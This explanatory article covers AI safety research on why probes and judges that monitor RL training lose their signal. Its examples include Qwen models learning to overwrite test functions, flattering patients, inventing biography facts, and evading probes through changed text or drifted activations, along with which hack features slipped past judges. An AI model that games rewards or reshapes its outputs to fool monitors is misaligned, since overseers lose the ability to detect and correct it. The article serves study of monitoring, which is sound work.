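# How safety detectors lose their signal when training removes or changes the behavior they detect

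## What a detector in training measures and why it can fall silent

In AI safety research, a detector is anything that scores a language model's text or internal activations for an unwanted behavior, such as deception, flattery or cheating on a test. Developers build one from examples of the behavior, then run it on new outputs and look at what scores high. Many detectors are used on a finished model, but others run during training, where the score often affects what the model learns. Training with this feedback makes the behavior rarer or changes its form, so the examples used to build the detector no longer resemble what the model does. The detector then flags fewer outputs, which can happen whether or not the behavior has become less common.

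In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, on programming exercises. Each exercise includes a note that a function, run_tests(), will check the answer. If the model writes its own run_tests() into the answer, that version replaces the real one, and a version that does nothing lets any answer pass. The model received 3 points for passing the tests, whether real or replaced, and 0.5 for code that compiles. Nobody prompted the model to cheat, but it learned to do so in every run on the standard exercises with no detector running. This is usually called reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way the designer did not intend.

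Suppose a trainer adds a detector for overwritten tests to a run of this kind and uses its score to discourage the hack. Early on, the detector flags 30% of the model's programs, and by the end it flags 0.1% (both figures are invented). The trainer cannot tell from the alarm rate alone whether the model has stopped overwriting its tests.

### How a probe produces a score

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations and outputs a score for one property. As the model processes a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). That list is the activation, or h for short. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, lay out how they fit probes to catch misuse of Google's Gemini models. For overwritten tests the same procedure would go like this:

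1. Collect completions, some that overwrite the tests and some that do not, and label each one.
2. Run every completion through the model and save the activations at one fixed layer, usually near the middle.
3. Fit a list of weights w and an offset b so that the score z = w·h + b comes out high for the bad completions and low for the good ones.
4. Pick a threshold, and flag any new completion that scores above it.

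Step 3 is often logistic regression. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a comparison of lie-detecting probes, gives the probability that a completion is bad as σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any score to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting chooses w and b so that these probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far an activation h lies along it.

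A probe has to return one score for a completion of many tokens. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes the most familiar kind, which reads a single layer at a single token. Others average over tokens. Wong and colleagues used a more elaborate probe that learns which tokens to weight, because simple probes in their early trials reacted to response length and the model evaded them as its answers grew longer. All these probes need little extra computation, since the model has already computed the activations. Kramár and colleagues' probes were about as accurate as prompted Gemini models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

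### Thresholds and rankings

The true positive rate is the share of bad completions that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of good ones it flags by mistake. Trainers normally fix the false positive rate first, by scoring known-good completions and setting the threshold so that only a chosen share, such as 5%, score higher. That rate then holds for completions like the ones they scored. The main coding probe in Wong and colleagues' experiments was trained on examples of deception and sycophancy, none of which involved the coding hack, overwriting tests. Its thresholds were set on the same sort of data. On coding answers, the 1% threshold flagged 0.8% of answers without the hack and 13% of those with it. The 5% threshold flagged 9.6% and 51%, and the 10% threshold flagged 39.7% and 88%.

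AUROC, the figure that papers most often report, is the chance that a detector scores a random bad example above a random good one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. It doesn't depend on a threshold, so the coding probe's AUROC was 0.84 at all three settings. A detector can rank examples well and still work poorly as an alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a probe on an AI agent that met malicious instructions hidden in the results of its tools. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but with the threshold locked to a 5% false-alarm budget, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions. The budget was strict, because an alarm on any safe attempt among ten tries at a task used it up, but a trainer who had looked only at the AUROC would have expected a far better result.

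Stricter thresholds also need more data. Under Gao's formula, certifying a false positive rate of 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent good examples, and certifying a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000.

### Judges, reward models and the training loop

A language-model judge is a second language model that reads the text and returns a verdict. The main judge in the coding experiment, a much larger Qwen model, received the exercise, the answer and a general description of reward hacking that did not mention the loophole, and returned a whole number from 0 to 10. A reward model is a network trained, usually on people's choices between pairs of responses, to score how good a response is. It works as a detector when the trainer uses that score to penalize an unwanted behavior. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the reward signal as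 at best a proxy for the real objective.

Reinforcement learning samples responses, called rollouts, from the model, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Rollouts are on-policy when they come from the current model rather than an earlier version or another source. Prevalence is the share of rollouts that show the unwanted behavior. Except in experiments with a known loophole, trainers can rarely observe prevalence and have only the alarm rate, which is the share of rollouts the detector flags.

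The coding experiment used group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which samples several rollouts for each prompt and grades each one against its own group. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) gives the grade, or advantage, as

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where r is the rollout's own reward. Rollouts with a positive A become likelier and those with a negative A less likely. If every rollout in a group earns the same reward, the group contributes almost nothing. Wong and colleagues sampled 16 rollouts for each of 16 prompts, 256 per step, for 400 steps.

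The trainer can use the detector in this loop to apply a reward penalty, subtracting an amount from a rollout's reward when the detector fires. The alternative is screening, which drops flagged rollouts from training. Most runs also include a KL penalty, which keeps the model's output probabilities close to those of a reference model, commonly a copy from the start of training. The KL penalty acts on outputs, so it doesn't directly limit how the network's internal activations change.

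### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, suppose a GRPO group contains 16 rollouts that all overwrite the tests successfully, so each earns 3.5 points. The detector flags 12 of them, and the trainer subtracts 3 points from each of those, which leaves 0.5. The group's mean is now 1.25 and its standard deviation is about 1.3, so each flagged rollout gets an advantage of about −0.58 and each of the four missed rollouts gets about +1.73. Because the group contains no honest rollout, the update favors whatever the four missed hacks have in common. If one of those four were instead an honest solution that also earned 3.5 points, the advantages would be the same, and the update would push toward honesty and toward concealment equally per rollout.

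A probe can also lose its signal when the trainer skips rewards and adjusts the model directly to lower the probe's score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) did this with harmfulness probes, including frozen probes, whose weights stay fixed while the model changes. Against the frozen probes, the training loss went to zero, meaning that the probes classified all the activations as harmless by a safe margin. The models' answers to harmful requests still scored above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, a scale of harmful compliance from 0 to 1.

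### Five explanations for the falling alarm rate

In the earlier example, the detector's alarms fell from 30% to 0.1%. If the trainer had set its threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1%, five explanations fit the drop, and several can be true at once.

| What may have happened | What it would mean for the trainer |
|---|---|
| The model no longer overwrites its tests. | Training worked, and the remaining alarms are false. |
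| The model overwrites them rarely. | Training mostly worked, but measuring what remains takes many more rollouts. |
| The text of the hack has changed. | The hack continues, and the detector needs examples of its new form. |
| The activations have moved. | The hack may continue, and the probe needs refitting or an older copy of the model to read. |
| Scores have shifted past a fixed threshold. | The detector may still rank rollouts well, and the threshold needs setting again. |

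The meaning of the final 0.1% alarm rate depends on the false positive rate assumed for the threshold. If the trainer had accepted a 5% false positive rate, honest programs alone should have kept the alarm rate near 5%, and a fall to 0.1% would have been a sign that the scores of honest programs had changed. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, a wholly honest model would produce the final figure, but so could a model whose hacks mostly score below the threshold.

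In semantic evasion, the model writes different text that the detector misclassifies, even when that text is run through the starting model. The same hack can take many forms, and a detector that catches one may misclassify another. Wong and colleagues saw replacement tests that returned immediately, tests that checked a few hard-coded answers, and tests that printed values without checking them.

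That last condition separates a change in the text from a change in the network. Take an early hack x₀ and a late one x₁, and write z_start and z_now for the probe's score through the starting model and the current one. The fall in score splits exactly in two:

z_now(x₁) − z_start(x₀) = [z_start(x₁) − z_start(x₀)] + [z_now(x₁) − z_start(x₁)].

The first bracket is the effect of the new text. The second is representation drift, the change in a probe's score when the same text goes through the trained model instead of the starting model. To compute this drift, the trainer needs a frozen snapshot, a fixed copy of the model, so that the probe can always read the same network. A judge reads only text, so drift in the trained model's activations cannot change its verdict on a given response.

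Drift by itself does not show that the model is dodging the probe. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze probes for properties such as harmfulness and private data, then fine-tuned the two models underneath them without training against the probes. After the commonest kind of light fine-tuning, AUROC had dropped by 0.05 or more in 43% of the comparisons. New probes on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the loss in the 42 cases that Duan checked, so the information had mostly survived and the old direction w no longer pointed at it. Representation evasion is the worse case: drift that lowers the probe's score while the unwanted behavior continues. Wong and colleagues found it in their runs with probe penalties. In either case the trainer can refit the probe, that is, train it again on the current model's activations, from its current weights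 or from scratch. (Refitting a judge or reward model uses the current outputs.)

A shifted threshold is a milder fault. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with an updated release. Across 18 such comparisons, AUROC never moved by more than 0.0058, but in the worst case the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts fixed this without new labels. These results count against a shifted threshold as the explanation for a detector that stops flagging, because the false positive rate at least doubled in ten of the comparisons and fell by half or more in only one. The updates were also ordinary releases whose training did not reward low scores.

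### Three jobs for a detector

How much it matters that a detector has fallen silent depends on what the trainer wanted it for. A detector used as a training signal has to separate good rollouts from bad ones within a group, because GRPO only compares rollouts in the same group. If the detector flags 30% of rollouts, a step of 256 contains about 77 flagged ones. If it flags 0.1%, a flagged rollout appears roughly once every four steps and the detector has no effect on training in nearly every group, which is harmless if the hack has gone.

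An alarm during training has to fire if the hack comes back, perhaps thousands of rollouts later, so it needs a threshold with known error rates on the current model. A final audit has to produce a trustworthy result only once, at the end, so the trainer can use slower and more expensive methods. The usual tool is a held-out detector, which the trainer keeps out of training and uses to check the result.

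A detector used in training can stop detecting a property that a new detector could still find. In the harmfulness experiments, probes fitted from scratch could still detect harmfulness in models where the frozen probes no longer did. When *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* kept updating the probes during training, new probes fitted afterward reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the two original models. This result is relevant to the current debate over whether to train on a model's internals at all, because the main objection is that doing so makes them useless for auditing.

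However, holding a detector out of training doesn't guarantee that it will keep working. When Wong and colleagues trained against one judge, its accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. They note that stronger judges or better prompts might have held up. All four judges used the same prompt, and a held-out detector that shares the weaknesses of the one used in training can lose its signal too.

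## How the signal fades as the behavior becomes rare

The most welcome explanation for a falling alarm rate is that the model overwrites its tests less often. Even then, the detector becomes less useful, although the hack looks the same and the detector catches the same share of hacks as at the start. This is because the chance that an alarm is correct, the size of the training update and the supply of new examples all depend on how often the hack occurs.

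### Most alarms become false

Take a detector with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, and let p be the prevalence. Bayes' rule gives the precision, which is the share of alarms that are real:

precision = 0.80p / (0.80p + 0.05(1 − p)).

The share of alarms that are correct is 64% when 10% of rollouts contain the hack, 14% when 1% do, and 1.6% when 0.1% do. At 0.1%, a run that samples 256 rollouts per step produces about 13 alarms per step, with a correct one roughly every five steps.

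The alarm rate barely reflects the later part of this decline. At the same three prevalences it is 12.5%, 5.8% and 5.1%, so the trainer sees a curve flatten near 5% while the hack becomes ten times rarer. It is possible to work backward, since

p = (alarm rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate),

but a small error in the false positive rate swamps the answer. If the real rate is 5.5% and the trainer assumes 5%, a wholly honest model appears to hack 0.7% of the time.

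A stricter threshold doesn't necessarily make alarms more reliable. The odds that an alarm is real equal the odds of the behavior multiplied by the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate. That ratio is 16 here. Wong and colleagues' coding probe had about the same ratio at its strictest threshold, so that threshold would hardly improve precision at any prevalence, and the probe would miss 87% of the hacks. For half the alarms to be real at 0.1% prevalence, the ratio must be about 1,000, so a detector that catches 80% of hacks would need a false positive rate of 0.08%.

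### Groups with nothing to compare

Because GRPO compares rollouts only within a group, a penalty that falls on all of them, or on none, cancels out. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call a group silent when all its rewards agree, and give the probability of this as p^G + (1 − p)^G for G rollouts. The first term is negligible for a rare behavior. With a perfect detector, then, the chance that a group of 16 gives the penalty anything to act on is

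1 − (1 − p)^16,

or about 81% at 10% prevalence, 15% at 1% and 1.6% at 0.1%. A step with 16 prompts goes from 13 useful groups to one every four steps.

*ExTra* (2026), a paper on exploration in reinforcement learning, proves that when all the rewards in a group are equal, only the KL penalty, if the run includes one, still changes the model. The penalty pulls the model toward the reference model, regardless of how often the reference model hacks.

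These percentages also assume that the hack is equally likely on every prompt. If it occurs on only a tenth of the prompts, with 10% prevalence on each, the average is still 1%, but only 8% of groups contain a hack instead of 15%. Real prompts can vary widely. Bay and Yearick looked at 215,608 math problems that the model Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each, with a reward for correct answers. They calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be silent, and that 11% of the problems would stay silent at any group size because the model had solved them in all 64 attempts or in none.

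When a group does contain a positive, meaning a rollout with the unwanted behavior, GRPO produces a strong update against it. For rewards with two possible values, Bay and Yearick prove that the update points from the average bad rollout toward the average good one, and that its size scales with √(k(G − k))/G when k of the G rollouts are good. For one bad rollout in 16, this factor is 0.24, about half its maximum of 0.5 for an even split. The bad rollout gets an advantage of −3.87 and each of the others gets +0.26. If nothing else in the reward varies, these numbers are the same for a penalty of 1 or 10 because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so raising the penalty cannot make up for missing positives.

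A single positive also gives an imprecise training signal. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) point out in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* that GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. The update therefore lowers the probability of both the line that disables the tests and the ordinary code around it, and it takes many examples for the effect on the ordinary code to average out.

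One remedy is to sample more. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups that provide no training signal and draws replacements. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 prompts, DAPO improved the hardest prompts fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. A hack at 0.1% prevalence would require far more sampling. Only about one group in 63 would contain the hack, so each usable group would take about 1,000 rollouts.

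If a detector sometimes flags honest rollouts, the penalty keeps producing gradients after the hack has nearly disappeared. At a 5% false positive rate, 56% of groups made up entirely of honest rollouts contain at least one false alarm. The resulting gradients push the model away from whatever the falsely flagged programs have in common. DAPO's filter would not remove the groups with false alarms.

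### Each tenfold reduction takes longer than the last

Suppression slows down even with a perfect detector and unlimited sampling. Consider a model with a single adjustable number θ, which hacks with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and loses c points each time. Its expected reward is −cp, and training proceeds like this:

1. Raising θ slightly raises p at a rate of p(1 − p), so the gradient of the expected reward is −c·p(1 − p).
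2. Training moves θ along that gradient, so dθ/dt = −c·p(1 − p), with the learning rate absorbed into the unit of time.
3. The change in p is p(1 − p) times the change in θ, which gives dp/dt = −c·p²(1 − p)², or about −c·p² when p is small.

One factor of p arises because the trainer can penalize the model only after it hacks. The other arises because a given change in θ has little effect on p when p is already close to zero.

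For small p, the solution is 1/p = 1/p₀ + ct, where p₀ is the starting prevalence. Cutting p to a tenth of its value takes 9/(cp) units of time, so going from 10% to 1% takes 90/c, and going from 1% to 0.1% takes 900/c. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves more generally that, for methods of this kind with learning rates up to 1, the shortfall from the best possible reward cannot shrink faster than in proportion to 1/t after enough steps.

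Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, speeds things up. The standard deviation of a penalty c that falls on a share p of rollouts is c√(p(1 − p)). Step 2 then becomes dθ/dt = −√(p(1 − p)), and for small p the result is

dp/dt ≈ −p^1.5.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives this law for GRPO with a perfect verifier. Under it, each tenfold reduction takes √10 (about 3.2) times as long as the previous one.

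However, the exponent of 1.5 assumes groups large enough to always contain some positives. In groups of 16, once p is well below 1/16, most groups contain no positives and contribute nothing to the update. The average update then shrinks in proportion to p instead of √p, which brings the exponent back to 2. The table shows the time each reduction takes in the one-parameter model. The last column uses Bay and Yearick's exact average over groups.

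| Fall in prevalence | No division, c = 1 | Division, very large groups | Division, groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 1% | 90 | 14 | 27 |
| 1% to 0.1% | 900 | 43 | 235 |
| 0.1% to 0.01% | 9,000 | 137 | 2,300 |

The first column scales with 1/c, so what matters there is how fast the times grow.

False alarms also restore the exponent of 2. In Rad and colleagues' model with a noisy verifier, the speed is proportional to the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. If the detector always penalizes a fixed share of honest rollouts, that standard deviation stops shrinking as p falls, so dividing by it no longer offsets the slowdown. For the detector with an 80% true positive rate and a 5% false positive rate, the law becomes dp/dt ≈ −3.4p². By the same reasoning, a task reward that varies within the group should have this effect,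 and in coding runs it usually varies.

In this model, the errors change the speed of suppression but not its direction, as long as the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate. Rad and colleagues tested this by adding random errors to the rewards of a small Qwen model learning to write Python. Accuracy rose when the true positive rate was the higher of the two and fell when it was the lower. This is an easy test, though, because a model cannot learn to produce random errors.

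### When an accurate detector gives no gradient

Similar results hold for full language models. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that the expected gradient for a prompt is at most

6Lγ · (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3),

where L is the length of the output and γ measures how sensitive the network's outputs are to its weights. The average reward doesn't appear in the bound. The theorem concerns the plain expected reward, without GRPO's division, and there the gradient of a sum of rewards is the sum of their gradients. The bound therefore applies to a detector's penalty on its own, even when the task reward varies.

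In three of the seven text-generation datasets in the 2023 experiments, many prompts had low rewards that barely varied, and reinforcement learning hardly raised those rewards. On NarrativeQA, a question-answering dataset, the reward on training prompts reached 0.10 with reinforcement learning alone and 0.54 when supervised training on correct answers came first. Raising the learning rate by a factor of 10, 100 or 1,000 made the results worse. The optimizer, Adam, rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so the prompts with little reward variation still contribute the same negligible share of it.

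More sampling would not have fully solved this. The same researchers built small classification tasks where they could compute the expected gradient exactly, without sampling. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward in reasonable time on inputs whose rewards barely varied at the start, while supervised training reached a high reward quickly.

Those models were stuck at a low reward, whereas a model that has almost stopped hacking has little left to gain from the penalty. Its vanishing gradient is much less worrying, unless even one hack in a thousand is unacceptable. But the penalty's gradient also vanishes if the model hacks in every rollout and the detector misses every hack, so the trainer can't tell from the vanishing gradient whether the model has almost stopped hacking or the detector is missing the hacks.

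*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, examines how developers evaluate reward models. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of output pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while the gradient depends on how far apart they are. The paper proves that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a language model arbitrarily slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the outputs the language model is likely to produce. As the reward variance falls, the time needed for a given gain grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. The paper also proves that a reward model can work well for one language model and give almost no variance for another. A language model can change enough during training for this to matter, so a detector that provides a useful training signal early on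 may not do so later.

Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*. They trained models to write practice problems that another model, the solver, would get right only some of the time. Running the solver on every new problem took a lot of compute, so they based the reward on a probe that predicted whether a problem was in the target difficulty range. Before training, they drew 512 samples from the problem writer and computed the variance of the reward they planned to use. One math probe had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positives and on negatives) of 0.61 and a reward variance of 0.008. A coding probe had nearly the same balanced accuracy, 0.62, but a reward variance of 0.116, about 14 times as high.

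To test whether this variance predicts the gain in reward, Wolf and colleagues did short training runs with 12 probes. The correlation between the two was 0.74 overall and 0.95 among the six math probes, but −0.20 among the six coding probes, whose variances were all between 0.11 and 0.14. They conclude that the measure is useful for identifying a probe with almost no signal but not for choosing between reasonable ones.

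Repeating the same check during training takes little compute, but the result is harder to interpret when the behavior is rare. If 0.1% of rollouts contain the behavior, a perfect detector that outputs only yes or no has a 60% chance of finding no positives in 512 rollouts, in which case the measured variance is zero. A detector with a 5% false positive rate has a variance of about 0.05, nearly all of it from false alarms, so high variance is only weak evidence that the penalty is acting on the right behavior. Low variance is still good evidence that the penalty is doing little.

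### The cost of fresh positives

Refitting a fading detector on new examples takes more rollouts as the behavior becomes rarer. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* used 750 harmful and 750 benign completions to fit its harmfulness probes. Collecting 750 positives from the current model takes about 7,500 rollouts at 10% prevalence, 75,000 at 1% and 750,000 at 0.1%. Wong and colleagues' runs produced 102,400 rollouts each, so a single refit at 0.1% would take more than seven runs' worth. A probe might need fewer positives, but collecting even 100 at that prevalence would take about 100,000 rollouts.

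Someone also has to find the positives. Without a reliable test for the behavior, that means labeling all 750,000 rollouts. The trainer could instead label only the rollouts flagged by the detector that catches 80% of hacks and falsely flags 5% of other rollouts. Because this detector misses a fifth of the hacks, the trainer would need about 940,000 rollouts to find as many positives, but would have to label only about 48,000 of them. However, the new training set would then include only hacks that the old detector already catches, and leave out the ones it misses, which are the most useful for refitting the detector.

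The harmfulness experiments avoided collecting new positive examples by refitting the detector on the same stored completions throughout, running them through the current model each time to get up-to-date activations. This works only while the stored text still resembles what the model would write. Trainers can also get positives by other means, such as prompting for the behavior, but these examples may differ from what the model produces on its own. Waiting to collect positives is the worst option, because they are easiest to find at the start of training and take about ten times as much work to find with each tenfold fall in prevalence.

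### Hacking that retreated and came back

A faded signal is mostly an inconvenience if the rare behavior stays rare. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, studied a case in which the behavior became more common. They used GRPO to train two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems. The rewards were the same as in Wong and colleagues' experiments, and the models could likewise overwrite the function that tested their code.

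For about the first ten steps, the models rewrote the tests in many rollouts, but most of these attempts failed because the new tests checked real answers and the models' own programs couldn't pass them. Between about steps 10 and 25, the models tried to solve the problems properly, with little success. After about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time with print statements that could not fail. By the end of training, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of the time on test problems and Llama-3.2-3B 78.9%. The pattern appeared in both models across five random seeds.

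Wu and Tang attribute the return of hacking to a shortage of reward from honest solutions. When given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, while the weaker Llama model still returned to hacking. The researchers then limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, trying limits from 50 down to 10. Hacking returned sooner at lower limits.

GRPO's arithmetic suggests how a few hacks could bring hacking back. Suppose that 15 honest attempts at a hard problem all fail and get a reward of 0.5, while one successful hack gets 3.5. The hack's advantage is +3.87 and each honest attempt's is −0.26, so the signs are reversed from the earlier case with one penalized rollout. If a detector flags the hack and subtracts 3 points, all 16 rewards are equal and the group no longer encourages hacking. If the detector misses the hack, the hack keeps its large advantage. A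 detector with almost nothing to flag can therefore still be preventing hacking from returning.

These runs show that a fall in hacking over 15 steps can be temporary, and that the hack can return in a different form. A detector fitted only to the early rewrites, which contained real checks, would have had to recognize print statements it had never seen. However, the runs had no detector penalty while hacking fell. The models stopped hacking because their hacks failed, so the study doesn't show that behavior suppressed by a detector will come back in the same way.

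Wu and Tang also tested a detector built without any hacks from the run. They took 60 pairs of sentences on non-coding topics, each pair contrasting a shortcut with an honest approach, and averaged the activation differences within pairs to get a direction. Scores along that direction separated hacking rollouts from the rest with an AUROC of 0.97. When they used the scores to reduce the rewards of suspicious rollouts during training, the best version lowered the final hacking rate to 24.9% for Phi-4-mini and 15.1% for Llama-3.2-3B.

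## How the signal fades when the behavior changes form

When hacking continues in a new form, as it did in Wu and Tang's runs, a detector can miss it because the text has changed or because the activations have changed. A trainer who kept a copy of the starting model can measure how much each change contributes.

### Reading the same rollouts through two models

The measurement needs rollouts that the trainer knows to be hacks:

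1. Save hacks from several stages of training.
2. Run each one through the starting model and score it with the original probe.
3. Run it through the checkpoint that wrote it and score it with the same probe.

The table gives invented average scores for a probe that flags anything above 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rollouts | Score through the starting model | Score through the model that wrote them | Representation drift |
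|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks from step 50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Hacks from step 100 | 0.45 | 0.44 | −0.01 |
| Hacks from step 200 | 0.42 | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| Honest programs from step 200 | 0.20 | 0.12 | −0.08 |

Between steps 50 and 100, the probe's score on the hacks falls by 0.31, and it falls by 0.30 even when the starting model reads the same text. This is semantic evasion, because the probe would have misclassified the new version of the hack from the beginning. By step 200 the score has fallen by 0.58, with 0.33 due to changes in the text and 0.25 due to drift in the model's representations. The drift counts as representation evasion because the model is still hacking.

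The honest programs are a control. The gap between their scores and the hacks' scores shrinks from 0.22 to 0.05, so lowering the threshold would not fix the alarm. If the honest programs' scores had also dropped by 0.25, the probe would still separate the two groups and a lower threshold would work. Running the late hacks through the starting model would undo the drift, but their average score would still be only 0.42, below the threshold.

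Step 1 is the hard part outside an experiment, because a trainer who could reliably identify hacks from late in training would hardly need the detector. Hacks saved from before the run are enough to measure drift but not to detect semantic evasion, which depends on what the model writes now.

Measuring how far a concept's direction has rotated inside the network is a poor substitute for measuring the detector's scores. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral-7B to give fewer harmful answers. In one run, the average difference between activations on harmful and safe answers rotated by about 50 degrees, but the original harmfulness probe still had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.87 in training without a penalty for harm.

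### Three environments in which a model learns to hack

Wong and colleagues tracked both kinds of evasion throughout training. Besides the coding task, they built two others in which Qwen3-4B learns to hack without prompting. They trained the model with GRPO for 400 steps on coding and medical questions and 200 steps on biographies, using ten random seeds for every setup. They trained their standard probes on out-of-domain data, meaning text about unrelated tasks that shows similar misbehavior.

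| Environment | The hack | What the probe learned from | AUROC on the environment's own examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Overwriting the tests | Deception, sycophancy and deliberate underperformance | 0.84 |
| Medical chat | Agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis | Sycophantic answers to other questions | 0.65 |
| Biography | Inventing facts | A labeled set of hallucinations | 0.68 |

In the medical task, an answer that matches a real doctor's reply earns 1 point, and a wrong answer that agrees with the patient earns 0.5. In the biography task, the reward depends on the number of facts, the share of them that Wikipedia supports and the quality of the writing. The number of facts counts double, which creates a loophole. Without a detector, the score for detail rose from 0.30 to 0.96 and the share of supported facts fell from 0.23 to 0.11.

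On the coding task, the researchers first tried subtracting 3 points whenever the detector fired. They counted a run as hacked if hacks outnumbered correct answers, or if the share of correct answers fell below half its starting level. Most runs were still hacked, whether the detector was a probe or a judge. The researchers then tested the trained models with the loophole closed. Models trained against the probe solved slightly fewer problems than the starting model. Models trained against the judge solved slightly more than the starting model, but far fewer than models trained without the loophole.

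### Semantic evasion came first

In every run with a probe penalty, the model first learned hacks that the probe misclassified even when it scored them using the starting model's activations. Representation evasion, with an average drift of −0.24 on a probe score that runs from 0 to 1, followed only after hacking had become the dominant behavior. A trainer who watches only for drift would therefore get the warning too late. Someone who examined only the final checkpoint would find both kinds of evasion and could easily mistake the shift in activations for what let the hack through.

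The drift was concentrated around the layer that the penalized probe read. Wong and colleagues fitted probes at five of the model's 36 layers but used only the one at layer 22 for the penalty. Scores fell substantially at layer 22 and somewhat at layer 18, stayed the same at layer 9, and rose slightly at layers 27 and 35.

Studies that set out to defeat detectors had already shown that a model's activations can shift until a probe no longer works, but drift from an ordinary reward penalty is more surprising. The equations in Fel and colleagues' paper show why. When the score comes from the model in training, the gradient of the average penalty has two parts:

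E[penalty × ∇ log π(rollout)] + E[∇ penalty],

where π(rollout) is the probability that the model writes that rollout and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights. The first part changes which texts the model tends to write, and the second changes the score of a fixed text. A reward penalty uses only the first part. The rollouts in a group also come from the same weights, so their scores differ because their texts differ. The penalty therefore rewards low-scoring text, and any fall in the score of a given text has to be a side effect of learning to write it.

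Fel and colleagues measured how much the second part of the gradient adds. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on an arithmetic game in which the answer sits in a file the model was told not to open. Under ordinary GRPO, the share of rollouts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. All their penalties based on internal scores nearly eliminated the behavior. They then ran a stored set of rollouts through the trained models and scored them with the original probe. The probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57 when training had used both parts, but only to between 0.87 and 0.90 without the second part. A reward penalty thus left the probe mostly usable in these runs. Unlike in the coding runs, however, the hack disappeared early, so the models had little further training on successful hacks.

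### Drift can happen without any hacking

One of Wong and colleagues' runs produced drift even though the model never hacked. They had set the probe's threshold low, and at the start it flagged about 60% of rollouts, all of them false alarms. By step 400 it flagged almost none, and the average drift was −0.2.

When the researchers tested the probe on stored hacks from other runs, it caught 48% of them, down from 89%. Monitoring this run would not have revealed the drop, since the outputs contained no hacks and the probe raised no alarms. If hacking had started later, the probe would have missed about half of it. This is only one run, but the result is a good reason to test a detector on stored examples even when nothing seems wrong.

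A model can also avoid being flagged by a detector if it stops attempting the task. In 12 of the 670 runs in the paper, most of them with a detector penalty, correct answers nearly disappeared and no recognizable hack replaced them. Some models wrote a one-line program that printed "Hello, world!", and others filled their answers with blank lines. When the probe flags most of the failed attempts in a group, an unflagged empty answer gets the highest reward. These collapses happened mainly under the strongest penalties, and drift averaged −0.62 in the collapsed runs that were trained against probes.

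### How the hacks changed under a judge

When a judge misses more hacks than before, the text it reads must have changed. Wong and colleagues used language models to find out how. One model compared rollouts from around the time hacking rose sharply with ordinary responses and proposed features that might matter. Another checked thousands of rollouts for each feature. The researchers then compared hacks from runs with and without a judge penalty.

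| Feature of the hack | Share of hacks without a judge | Share of hacks with a judge | Correlation with the judge being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation after the code | 5% | 29% | −0.03 |
| Printed test cases with labels | 5% | 21% | −0.03 |
| Prose before the code | 20% | 37% | +0.13 |
| Comment admitting that the code is broken, unfinished or inefficient | 42% | 6% | +0.17 |

The paper emphasizes the first two rows. Hacks with an explanation after the code became almost six times as common, and the judge was slightly more likely to miss them, although it was instructed not to take comments and explanations at face value. However, a correlation of −0.03 accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in the judge's verdicts, so explanations alone cannot have hurt detection much.

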